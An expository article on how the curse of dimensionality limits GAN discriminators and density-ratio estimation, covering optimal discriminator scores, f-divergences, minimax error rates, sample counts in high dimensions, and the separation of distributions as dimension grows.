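# The curse of dimensionality in discriminators and density-ratio estimation

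## What a discriminator estimates and how a generator uses it

A discriminator is a classifier that scores a piece of data, such as an image, by how likely it is to be real rather than machine-generated. Its best-known use is in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where a second network, the generator, uses the discriminator's scores to improve its output. Statisticians use the same kind of classifier to learn how two distributions differ when they have samples from each. In both settings the score estimates a density ratio, which is how common data of this sort are in one distribution divided by how common they are in the other. The estimate depends on samples near the point being scored, and there are rarely enough of them when the data have many coordinates. This shortage is one form of the curse of dimensionality.

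### Densities and samples

A probability density describes where samples fall. In one dimension, a density of 0.3 at a point means that an interval of width 0.01 around it holds about 0.3 × 0.01 of the samples, or 0.3 per cent. With more coordinates, the interval becomes a small box, and the density is the probability inside the box divided by its volume. A ratio of two densities is simpler to interpret, since a ratio of 3 at a point means that samples from the first distribution fall near it three times as often as samples from the second.

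Some generative models can compute a density for any input, but sampling from them can be slow. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, gives the example of WaveNet, a speech model that produced one value at a time and needed two minutes of computing for a second of audio. A GAN's generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ of random numbers into a sample $x = G(z)$ in a single pass. It has no usable formula for the density of its output, because finding that density would mean integrating over all the noise vectors that lead to a given region. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, call such models implicit and note that simulators in climate science and population genetics have the same limitation. We can still draw samples from these models, so the way to fit them is to compare their samples with real ones.

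### The training loop

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, made the comparison with a second network. Their discriminator $D$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that its input is real, and the two networks pull one objective in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

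$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is largest when real samples score near 1, and the second is largest when generated samples score near 0. The negative of this expression is the ordinary logarithmic loss of a two-class classifier.

Training alternates between the networks:

1. Draw a batch of real samples and a batch of noise vectors, and pass the noise through the generator.
2. Change the discriminator's weights a little to raise the objective.
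3. Draw fresh noise and change the generator's weights a little to lower it.

The discriminator may take several steps for each step of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step, the option that requires the least computation. They did not train the discriminator to completion each time because that would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting.

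### The best possible score at one point

Suppose the discriminator could take any value at each point $x$, with no need for neighbouring points to have similar values. Written as an integral, the objective is

$$\int \big[\,p_{\text{real}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx,$$

and the way to maximise it is to maximise the bracket at every $x$ separately. Call the two densities at that point $a$ and $b$ and the score $y$. The derivative of $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ is $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero when $y = a/(a+b)$. The second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum:

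$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

Dividing $D^*$ by $1-D^*$ cancels their shared denominator and leaves $p_{\text{real}}/p_{\text{gen}}$. The logit, which is the network's output before the sigmoid converts it to a probability, equals $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. At the optimum, the logit is therefore the logarithm of the density ratio.

At a point where the real density is 0.3 and the generated density is 0.1, the best score is $D^* = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75$, the density ratio is $0.75/0.25 = 3$, and the logit is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The bracketed expression equals −0.225 at a score of 0.75, compared with −0.277 at 0.5 and −0.262 at 0.9. If both densities are a hundred times smaller, the best score is still 0.75, but the penalty for missing it is also a hundred times smaller. Training on the average loss therefore does very little to correct the score where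 both densities are low.

The formula assumes equal numbers of real and generated samples. If there are $n$ real and $n'$ generated ones, Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan show by Bayes' rule that the ratio is $\frac{D}{1-D}\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$. With twice as many generated samples as real ones, the best score in the example falls to 0.6. The raw odds are then 1.5, and multiplying by 2 recovers the ratio of 3. GAN training can usually ignore this correction because it draws equal batches, but an estimate of the ratio itself needs it whenever the sample sizes differ.

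*Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2019) stresses that the unrestricted optimum at $x$ depends only on the two densities at $x$. A real network cannot choose its value at each point separately, and being able to would not help, because almost no point in the space has a training sample exactly on it. The score at such a point has to come from nearby samples.

### What reaches the generator

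Only the second term of the objective involves the generator, so real samples affect it solely through the shape they have given the discriminator. Write $f$ for the logit, $\ell$ for the generator's loss as a function of the logit, and $\theta$ for the generator's weights. The chain rule splits the gradient into three factors:

$$\frac{\partial\, \ell(f(x))}{\partial \theta} = \ell'(f(x)) \;\cdot\; \nabla_x f(x) \;\cdot\; \frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}, \qquad x = G_\theta(z)$$

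Zhou and colleagues describe the first factor as a scalar that sets only the size of the step. The middle factor is the discriminator's gradient at the generated sample, a vector that points in the direction that would raise the sample's score fastest. The last factor comes from the generator.

That scalar can still be small enough to stop training. With the original loss, $\log(1-D)$, it equals $-D(x)$, so the generator receives only a thousandth of the slope from a sample that scores 0.001. This happens early in training, when the generator is poor and almost any discriminator can reject its output. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D$, which changes the scalar to $-(1-D(x))$, or −0.999 for the same sample, and leaves the direction unchanged.

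At the optimum, the gradient of the discriminator's logit equals the gradient of the log density ratio. If the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated data follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, the log ratio is $2-2x$. At $x=2$, the density ratio is about 0.135 and the discriminator's score is about 0.12. The slope of the logit is −2, so increasing the logit moves a generated sample left, towards the real data.

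Adding a small ripple to the discriminator changes its logit to $2-2x+0.05\sin(100x)$. The estimated ratio is never wrong by more than about 5 per cent, and the average classification loss rises by less than 0.001. But the slope now swings between −7 and +3, and at more than a third of positions it pushes samples away from the real data, so a good classification loss does not guarantee a usable slope. Adding 3 to the logit everywhere instead leaves every slope unchanged but makes every ratio wrong by a factor of about 20. A GAN depends mainly on the slope, with the value setting the step size, whereas most other uses of a density ratio depend on the value.

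### Measures of the gap between two distributions

Which distance between the real and generated distributions does the generator reduce? That depends on the loss. The commonest building block is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log density ratio under the first distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For the two normal curves above, it is the average of $2-2x$ over the real data, which is 2 nats. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value, and it is infinite if $P$ puts probability where $Q$ has none.

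The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with their equal mixture $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ for distributions with no overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that with an optimal discriminator the GAN objective equals $2\,\mathrm{JS} - \log 4$. The objective is then about −1.386 when the generator matches the data distribution, and 0 when the discriminator can separate real from generated samples without error.

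Both divergences belong to a larger family. Choose a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and define the f-divergence

$$D_f(P\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[f(r(x))\big], \qquad r(x)=p(x)/q(x).$$

(This $f$ is a fixed curve, unrelated to the logit.) Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, showed that any member of the family can train a generator. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, gives a short derivation of the loss. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines, so for a true ratio $r=p/q$ and any guess $u$,

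$$f(r)\ge f(u)+(r-u)f'(u).$$

Multiply by $q$ and integrate. Since $rq=p$, the unknown ratio drops out and only averages over samples remain:

$$D_f(P\|Q)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[f'(u(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[u(x)f'(u(x))-f(u(x))\big]$$

If the curve has no straight stretches, the two sides are equal only when $u$ is the true ratio everywhere. Training a network to maximise the right-hand side therefore estimates the ratio and the divergence together. Shannon writes $u=e^{d}$, where $d$ is the network's output, so the optimal $d$ is the log density ratio for any choice of $f$. The choice of $f$ changes how heavily each error is penalised, as the terms below show ($\sigma$ is the function that turns a logit into a probability).

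| Divergence | Averaged over real samples | Averaged over generated samples and subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| KL | $d$ | $e^{d}-1$ |
| Reverse KL | $1-e^{-d}$ | $d$ |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)+\tfrac12\log 2$ | $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)-\tfrac12\log 2$ |

A generated sample with a mistaken logit of 10 adds about 22,000 to the KL loss but less than 5 to the Jensen–Shannon loss, so one bad score can dominate a batch's KL loss.

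The choice of divergence also matters when the generator cannot reproduce the data. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single normal distribution to a mixture of several. The best fit had mean 1.01 and standard deviation 1.83 under KL, and mean 1.58 and standard deviation 1.63 under reverse KL. Shannon notes that all f-divergences agree up to a constant factor once the two distributions are close. Shannon also notes that generators trained to maximise $\log D$ approximately minimise a multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(M\|P)$, where $P$ is the distribution of the real data, rather than the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

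The Wasserstein distance works differently. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, and for the two normal curves it is simply 2. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, trained a generator on it by way of an equivalent formula:

$$W(P,Q)=\max_{\text{Lipschitz constant of } f\,\le\,1}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(x)]$$

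The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is its steepest rate of change, the smallest $k$ for which $|f(x)-f(y)|\le k\,\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. Without a limit on this constant, $f$ could be arbitrarily large and the maximum would be meaningless. Other restrictions on $f$ give other distances, known together as integral probability metrics.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the difference between the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance with a simple example. Put all the real data at 0 and all the generated data at $t$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every $t$ other than 0, so moving the generated point closer doesn't reduce it until the point reaches 0. The Wasserstein distance is $|t|$, which shrinks as the point approaches 0. For positive $t$, the function $f(x)=-x$ attains the maximum in the dual form of the Wasserstein distance,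 and its slope of −1 means the generator can increase $f$ by moving the point toward 0.

A network used as $f$ is called a critic because its output is not a probability. The output also cannot be converted into a density ratio. For example, the critic $-x$ is optimal both for unit-variance normal distributions centered at 0 and 2 and for those centered at 0 and 10, but the log ratio is $2-2x$ in the first case and $50-10x$ in the second.

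### Where else density ratios serve

Most of the other uses rely on the identity that the average of any quantity under $P$ equals its average under $Q$ after weighting each sample by $p/q$. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in molecular simulation, climate attribution and the evaluation of new decision policies from old logs.

- **Covariate shift.** When training and test inputs follow different distributions, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, weight each training example by the test-to-training ratio, which makes standard methods consistent again; *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) gets these weights from a classifier, with the correction for class sizes.
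- **Mutual information.** How much one variable reveals about another is the average log ratio between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if independent, and *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) uses a classifier's logits as a baseline for estimating it.
- **Noise-contrastive estimation.** This method, which *Variational Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2018) extends, fits a model whose density is known only up to a constant by training it to separate data from noise of the user's choosing.
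- **Simulation-based inference.** A simulator produces outcomes from parameters without giving their probability, and Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, list this among the problems where an estimated ratio stands in for the missing likelihood.

### Why not estimate two densities and divide?

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011) report in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* that estimating two densities separately and dividing one by the other does not perform well in practice. One reason is that division can magnify a small error in the denominator. Suppose the true densities are 0.3 and 0.001, a ratio of 300. If the estimate of the second is off by 0.0005, which would hardly be visible on a plot of the density, the estimated ratio is 200 or 600.

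The other reason is that estimating the ratio takes less information than estimating both densities. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) appeals to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a harder problem as a step towards an easier one. Two distributions of photographs may each be very complicated but differ only in brightness. Everything else then cancels in the ratio, leaving a simple function of brightness that a classifier can learn directly. If the difference is itself complicated, there is no such simplification, and the classifier needs samples wherever the ratio changes.

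## How many samples a reliable score needs

### Counting neighbours

The simplest discriminator has no weights to train. To score a point $x$, draw a small cube around it, count the real and generated samples inside, and take the share that are real. If the cube holds $a$ real and $b$ generated samples, the local count is $k=a+b$ and the score is $\hat D=a/k$. This share estimates the optimal score $D^*$ as long as the two datasets have the same size and the density ratio barely changes across the cube. Its random error is the one that pollsters quote for a proportion, where $D$ is the true share:

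$$\text{standard error of }\hat D=\sqrt{\frac{D(1-D)}{k}}$$

At the earlier example point, the real density is 0.3 and the generated density is 0.1, so $D=0.75$. The standard error is 0.043 with 100 neighbours and 0.14 with 10. With 10 neighbours there is also a 6 per cent chance that all of them are real, which makes the estimated ratio $a/b$ infinite.

Once both counts are reasonably large, the relative standard error of $a/b$ is about $\sqrt{1/a+1/b}$. For 75 real and 25 generated neighbours, it is 23 per cent. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes about 530 neighbours at $D=0.75$ and 400 at $D=0.5$. At $D=0.99$ it takes about 10,000, because only one neighbour in a hundred is then a generated sample, and the small generated count causes nearly all of the error.

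### The count in many dimensions

The expected local count is the number of samples times the probability that one of them lands in the cube. For a cube of side $h$ in $d$ dimensions,

$$\mathbb{E}[k]\approx N\,q(x)\,h^d,$$

where $N$ is the total number of samples and $q(x)$ is their pooled density near $x$. Suppose the samples fall uniformly in the unit cube, so that $q=1$. The middle column below gives the total needed for 100 neighbours in a cube of side 0.2. The last column fixes the total at a million instead and gives the side of the cube that holds 100 of them.

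| Dimension $d$ | Total for 100 neighbours at side 0.2 | Side of the cube holding 100 of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 312,500 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 977 million | 0.40 |
| 100 | about $8\times10^{71}$ | 0.91 |

The log ratio of the two normal curves centred at 0 and 2 has a slope of −2, so the ratio changes by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or 22 per cent, between the centre of a cube of side 0.2 and its face. That side is reasonable because the change is about as large as the random error with 100 neighbours. The billion samples at $d=10$ are an underestimate, since a cube of side 0.2 fits wholly inside the unit cube at only 11 per cent of points. At the rest, part of the cube lies outside, where there are no samples.

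*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) traces the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to Richard Bellman, who used it for this exponential growth in volume. Asking for fewer than 100 neighbours does not help much, because just covering a unit region at a resolution of 0.1 takes $10^{100}$ cells when $d=100$ (*Cursive*, 2026).

Widening the cube until it holds enough samples works at $d=2$ but not at $d=100$. A cube of side 0.91 spans nearly the whole range of every coordinate, so the 100 samples in it may have little in common with $x$. Measuring closeness by ordinary distance has the same problem. Two random points in the 100-dimensional unit cube are 4.1 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.24, so most samples are about equally far away. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) discusses this concentration of distances and gives the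 size of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, as 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. If those images were uniform noise, the cube holding 100 of them would have a side of 0.998.

Image discriminators can work mainly because photographs are far from uniform noise. But problems can arise even in modest dimensions. Izbicki, Lee and Schafer (2014), in *High-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation with Extensions to Approximate Likelihood Computation*, compared ratio estimators on a galaxy survey with 5,000 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled galaxies and 10 brightness measurements for each. They left out methods that divide one density estimate by another, because the estimated density in the denominator was close to zero at many galaxies, which made the ratio infinite. For comparison, if 10,000 samples were spread uniformly over a ten-dimensional unit cube, a smaller cube of side 0.2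 inside it would contain an average of 0.001 samples.

### How wide to make the neighbourhood

A wider neighbourhood holds more samples, which reduces random error (variance). But it also averages the ratio over points where it differs from its value at $x$, which adds systematic error (bias). Holzmann and Meister (2026), in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation*, worked out how accurate the estimate can be under any choice of width.

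The simplest of their estimators divides two kernel density estimates. A kernel $K$ is a weight that depends on how far a sample lies from $x$ and drops to zero beyond distance $h$. With $n$ real samples $x_i$ and $n'$ generated samples $x'_j$, the estimate is

$$\hat r(x)=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)}{\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{j=1}^{n'}K\!\left(\frac{x-x'_j}{h}\right)}.$$

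If $K$ gives every sample in the neighbourhood the same weight, this is $(a/n)/(b/n')$, which is the neighbour count corrected for unequal sample sizes.

How much bias a given width causes depends on the smoothness of the ratio, which a number $\beta$ measures. At $\beta=1$ the ratio is Lipschitz, so moving a distance $h$ changes it by at most a constant times $h$. At $\beta=2$ its slope is Lipschitz as well, and a flat plane fits the ratio near $x$ with an error of order $h^2$. In general the bias is of order $h^\beta$. Leaving out a term that vanishes once the neighbourhood holds plenty of generated samples, Holzmann and Meister's bound on the mean squared error is

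$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r(x)-r(x))^2\big]\;\le\; C\left(\frac{1}{n h^d}+\frac{1}{n' h^d}+h^{2\beta}\right).$$

The first two terms are the reciprocals of the local counts, up to constants. Take $n'=n$ for simplicity. Shrinking $h$ lowers the last term and raises the others, and the best compromise makes them about equal: $h^{2\beta}=1/(nh^d)$, or $h=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$. Putting this width back into the bound gives a squared error of order

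$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

With a million samples, $\beta=1$ and all constants set to 1, the typical error equals the best neighbourhood width. Both are 0.01 at $d=1$, where the neighbourhood holds 10,000 samples. At $d=10$ they are 0.32 and the neighbourhood holds 10 samples. At $d=100$ they are 0.87 and the neighbourhood holds about one sample.

The ratio of two kernel estimates reaches this rate only for $\beta$ up to 1. Suppose the true ratio slopes upwards to the right and more of the generated samples near $x$ lie to the right of $x$. The average over the neighbourhood is then too high, even if the slope is constant. For $\beta=2$, Holzmann and Meister remove this error by fitting a plane to the ratio inside the neighbourhood, and for greater smoothness they fit polynomials of higher degree. Their method requires only the ratio to be smooth. The two densities can be so irregular that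 no method could estimate either consistently, which formalises the reason for not estimating them separately.

Holzmann and Meister show that $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ is the minimax rate, meaning that no estimator's worst-case error can fall faster. As a rough argument, suppose the generated density is known and equal to 1 everywhere, so the ratio is just the real density. The real density is either also 1 everywhere or has a small bump added, with width $h$ and height $h^\beta$, about the tallest that the smoothness limit allows at that width. The region of the bump holds about $nh^d$ real samples, and the bump changes that number by about $nh^{d+\beta}$. Chance alone changes it by about $\sqrt{nh^d}$. Once $h$ is below $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, the bump's effect is smaller than the chance variation, so we can't tell from the samples whether the bump exists. Any estimate must then be wrong by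 about half the bump's height in one of the two cases.

The root-mean-square error falls as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, so halving it takes $2^{\,2+d/\beta}$ times as much data.

| Dimension $d$ | Data multiplier, $\beta=1$ | Data multiplier, $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 128 | 23 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 100 | about $5\times10^{30}$ | about $5\times10^{15}$ |

An ordinary average, by contrast, needs 4 times the data to halve its error in any dimension. Smoothness helps a lot, but it has to grow with the dimension to keep the multiplier small. At $d=100$, a multiplier of 8 requires smoothness $\beta=100$.

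Estimating the slope of the density ratio takes more data than estimating its value, which matters for GANs because the generator moves its samples along the discriminator's slope. Holzmann and Meister's method also estimates the ratio's derivatives, and the squared error for a first derivative falls as $n^{-2(\beta-1)/(2\beta+d)}$. With $d=10$ and $\beta=2$, halving the unsquared error takes 16,384 times the data for the slope, versus 128 times for the value.

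### A bound from the nearest sample

Kitazawa (2025), in *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, reached an exponential dependence by a shorter route, for estimators trained with the f-divergence losses that GANs also use. The theorem covers data in a bounded region of at least three dimensions. It assumes that the log of the true ratio has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the trained estimator has Lipschitz constant $K$. With $n$ samples from each distribution, the average error of the ratio is then at most of order

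$$\frac{\text{diameter of the region}}{n^{1/d}}\,\Big(L\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}+K\Big),$$

where the expectation is over the distribution in the denominator. Similar bounds hold for the root-mean-square error and for higher powers, with higher moments of $r$ inside the bracket.

The proof compares each point $x$ with its nearest sample. A cube needs a side of about $n^{-1/d}$ to contain one of the $n$ samples on average, so the nearest sample is roughly that far from $x$. Kitazawa assumes that the estimator's error at the samples is at most about $1/\sqrt n$. Between the nearest sample and $x$, the true ratio changes by at most an amount proportional to $L$ times the distance, and the estimate by at most $K$ times the distance. The error at $x$ is at most the sum of these changes and the error at the sample. The same theorem gives a lower bound with the same $n^{-1/d}$ rate. For the root-mean-square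 error and higher powers, this bound also grows with the KL divergence between the distributions.

This rate is faster than the minimax rate. For a Lipschitz ratio at $d=10$, Kitazawa's bound would halve the error with 1,024 times the data instead of 4,096. The difference comes from the assumption about the samples. A discriminator in training has only one label at each sample, real or generated, which gives very little information about the ratio. It has to average over many neighbours to estimate the ratio accurately, even at a training sample. Kitazawa's rate does not account for this averaging, so the minimax rate is safer for planning.

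Kitazawa also trained networks on synthetic data with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. One distribution was a standard normal, and the other was the same normal shifted by $\sqrt6$ in a random direction, which keeps the KL divergence at 3 nats regardless of the dimension. The networks had six layers with 1,024 units in each hidden layer, and training stopped when the loss on held-out data no longer improved. Training sets ranged from 1,000 to 16,000 samples, with 100 repetitions. Errors rose with the dimension for both losses and all three error measures. Replacing the shifted normal with a mixture of up to four normals made little difference.

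The experiment is good evidence that more dimensions make the task harder when the gap between the distributions stays the same, but weak evidence for exponential growth. The true log ratio of two shifted normals is linear, so a logistic regression with 201 coefficients could represent it exactly at $d=200$, and its error would fall about fourfold as the sample grew from 1,000 to 16,000. Under the $n^{-1/d}$ rate, the same increase would lower the error by 5 per cent at $d=50$ and by about 1 per cent at $d=200$. A network that does badly here has failed to find the linear solution, whereas the minimax bound concerns problems that have no simple solution.

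### Neural networks also depend on their neighbours

No practical discriminator counts the samples in a cube, but the limit from the bump argument still applies, because it holds for every method that works from samples. This partly answers the objection that a neural network learns patterns that hold across the whole space. It leaves open whether networks reach that limit and how they behave between the samples.

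Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) proved in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* that a ReLU network trained with a logistic loss, as a discriminator is, attains a squared error of $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ up to powers of $\log n$. The network must become deeper as the number of samples $n$ grows. A least-squares loss gives the same exponent, so if the ratio has no structure beyond smoothness, a network only matches the kernel methods. The bound is too loose to indicate the size of the error, because its logarithmic factor, $\log n$ raised to a power above 11, exceeds a trillion at a million samples. The theorem also excludes heavy-tailed ratios, such as the ratio of two normal densities that differ only in their means.

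The loss alone does not determine the discriminator's values between training samples. Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021) show in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* that if the discriminator may be any function, two discriminators that agree at every training sample have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Their slopes can differ too, so the generator's gradient is undefined unless something besides the loss restricts the discriminator, as the architecture and training procedure do in practice. Franceschi and colleagues study the limit of infinitely wide layers, where training changes the discriminator by a weighted sum of kernel functions, one for each training sample. The architecture and the distribution of the initial weights determine the kernel's shape.

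A gradient penalty, which charges the discriminator for steep changes, leads to a similar formula. Asokan and Seelamantula (2023), in *Data Interpolants*, solved for the best possible critic under the Wasserstein loss with such a penalty. For the ordinary penalty on first derivatives in three or more dimensions, and with samples in place of the densities, it is

$$f(x)\;\propto\;\sum_{\text{real}}\|x-x_i\|^{2-d}\;-\;\sum_{\text{generated}}\|x-x'_j\|^{2-d}.$$

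In three dimensions, this is the electric potential produced by positive charges at the real samples and negative charges at the generated ones. At $d=10$, each sample's weight falls with the eighth power of its distance, so a sample half as far away counts 256 times as much. The critic still compares real with generated samples near $x$, but their weight falls smoothly with distance instead of being cut off at the edge of a cube.

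A penalty on derivatives of order $m$ changes the power to $2m-d$ (with an extra logarithm in some cases), and once $2m$ exceeds $d$, distant samples weigh more than close ones. Asokan and Seelamantula got the best results with $m$ near $d/2$, in tests on normal distributions with up to 63 dimensions. Penalising derivatives of order $d/2$ amounts roughly to assuming that much smoothness, and in the minimax formula $\beta=d/2$ gives a multiplier of 16 whatever the dimension. The improvement is therefore about what the stronger assumption should give, and isn't evidence of a way around the curse. Asokan and Seelamantula also acknowledge that their method suffers from the curse, as other kernel methods do. Their main image experiments use codes of 16 to 128 numbers from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images.

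Both formulas come from standard ways of analysing networks, and both are weighted sums over the training samples, so the fact that a network does not explicitly count neighbours is no argument against the curse. But the formulas describe idealised discriminators. Real layers have finite width, and practical penalties apply at the samples or on lines between them, whereas Asokan and Seelamantula's penalty applies evenly throughout the space. A trained convolutional network may also treat two images as close when they share a texture or a shape, even if their pixels differ a great deal. The formulas therefore do not prove that a real discriminator relies on its nearest neighbours in pixel space.

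### What the exponential bound assumes

The minimax rate describes the hardest ratio to estimate that is consistent with what we know beforehand. If we know only that the ratio has smoothness $\beta$, the bump could be anywhere, and we need the full number of samples the rate implies. If we also know something that rules out most of the bumps, we need fewer samples.

The ratio may depend on only a few coordinates. Suppose it changes along one known axis and is constant along the other 99. Then a slab 0.2 wide along that axis can replace the small cube, and 500 uniform samples put 100 neighbours in it regardless of the dimension. Kitazawa remarks that in such cases the lower dimension determines the bounds. A discriminator that has to find the axis needs more than 500 samples, but far fewer than $8\times10^{71}$.

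Weak dependence between the coordinates also helps. The standard rate for a histogram in $p$ dimensions is $n^{-1/(2+p)}$. *Breaking the Curse with BAND* (2026) estimates distributions in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. It replaces $p$ in the exponent with a term that grows with the number of those others, though the rate also gains a factor proportional to $p$. For density ratios, *Is Spectral Self-Supervised Learning a Minimax Optimal Method of Density Ratio Estimation?* (Waida and Kanamori, 2026) studies pairs of data points, such as two altered copies of one photograph, and estimates the ratio of their joint density to the product of their separate densities. Under a smoothness assumption alone, the estimator matches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. It converges faster when the pairs come from an augmentation process that makes the ratio a combination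 of finitely many basis functions.

All the calculations above assume that the samples have positive density throughout a $d$-dimensional volume. When the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the intrinsic dimension can replace $d$, as *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (2025) finds for the complexity of its discriminators.

A task may need only a single average over the whole space, which can draw on all the samples, rather than the ratio at every point. Holzmann and Meister show that their method estimates the KL divergence with a squared error of order $1/n$, as for an ordinary mean, if the smoothness $\beta$ of the ratio is greater than $d/2$. At $d=10$ that means a smoothness above 5, which is a strong assumption, and for less smooth ratios the exponent again depends on the dimension. Restricting the discriminator to a network of fixed size also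 makes the task easier. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that the data needed to measure the gap such a network can detect grow with its number of parameters.

None of these conditions follows from the loss or the network's size. Anyone who expects a discriminator to work in a thousand dimensions is assuming that at least one of them holds, and it helps to know which.

### Real samples are the scarce ones

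In covariate shift and most other uses of density ratios, both datasets are limited, and Holzmann and Meister's rate depends on the size of the smaller one. In a GAN, the number of real samples is fixed, but the generator can produce as many samples as the available compute allows.

With 75 real and 25 generated neighbours, the relative error of the ratio was 23 per cent. With unlimited generated samples and the correction for unequal numbers, the term $1/b$ disappears and the error falls to 12 per cent. It cannot fall further without more real data. Ten generated neighbours for every real one already bring the random error within 5 per cent of its lower limit. The minimax argument supports the same conclusion, because the full rate in the number of real samples applies even when the generated density is known exactly. Old generated samples help little, because the generator's distribution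 changes with every update and the discriminator has to estimate the current ratio.

Before training, it is useful to work out how many real samples lie near the generator's outputs, because the generator's gradient is computed at those points. For example, suppose there are 50,000 real samples from a standard normal distribution, and the generator's output is centred 2 units away along one axis. In one dimension, an interval of width 0.2 at the centre of the generator's output contains about 540 real samples. In ten dimensions, a cube of side 0.2 at the same place contains 0.00000007 real samples on average. Drawing more generated samples does not change this number.

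## When real and generated data are too far apart

A discriminator can estimate the density ratio poorly in high dimensions even if the log ratio is simple enough to learn without nearby samples. Small differences in many coordinates add up until the real and generated samples no longer overlap. The discriminator then separates them easily, but the samples provide little information about how large the ratio is.

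### Small differences that add up

Suppose the real data have $d$ independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generated data are the same except that every coordinate has mean 0.5. With one coordinate, the best classifier is right only 60 per cent of the time. With more, the log ratios of the separate coordinates add:

$$\log r(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\tfrac18-\tfrac12 x_i\right)=\tfrac{d}{8}-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i$$

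The log ratio's average over the real data is the KL divergence, $d/8$. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, point out that when two normal distributions share a covariance, their log ratio is also normally distributed. Its mean is $+\mathrm{KL}$ over real samples and $-\mathrm{KL}$ over generated ones, and its variance is $2\,\mathrm{KL}$ in both cases. The distance between the means therefore grows in proportion to $d$, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt d$. At $d=100$ the means are ±12.5 and the standard deviation is 5. At $d=1{,}000$ they are ±125 and 15.8.

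| Dimension $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Best possible accuracy | Share of generated samples that supply half the average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 79% | 6% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 99.4% | 3 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 125 | practically 100% (one error in about $10^{15}$) | about 1 in $10^{56}$ |

The ratio always averages 1 over the generated distribution, but as the gap widens, that average depends increasingly on a few generated samples that look real, as the last column shows. At $d=100$, a batch of 10,000 generated samples will almost certainly contain none of the samples that contribute half of the average.

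Sparse neighbourhoods don't cause the problem here, because the log ratio is linear and a logistic regression with 1,001 coefficients can represent it exactly at $d=1{,}000$. But if we train this regression on 10,000 samples of each kind, it separates them perfectly. The logistic loss then has no minimum, because doubling all the coefficients moves every sample further onto its correct side and so always lowers the loss.

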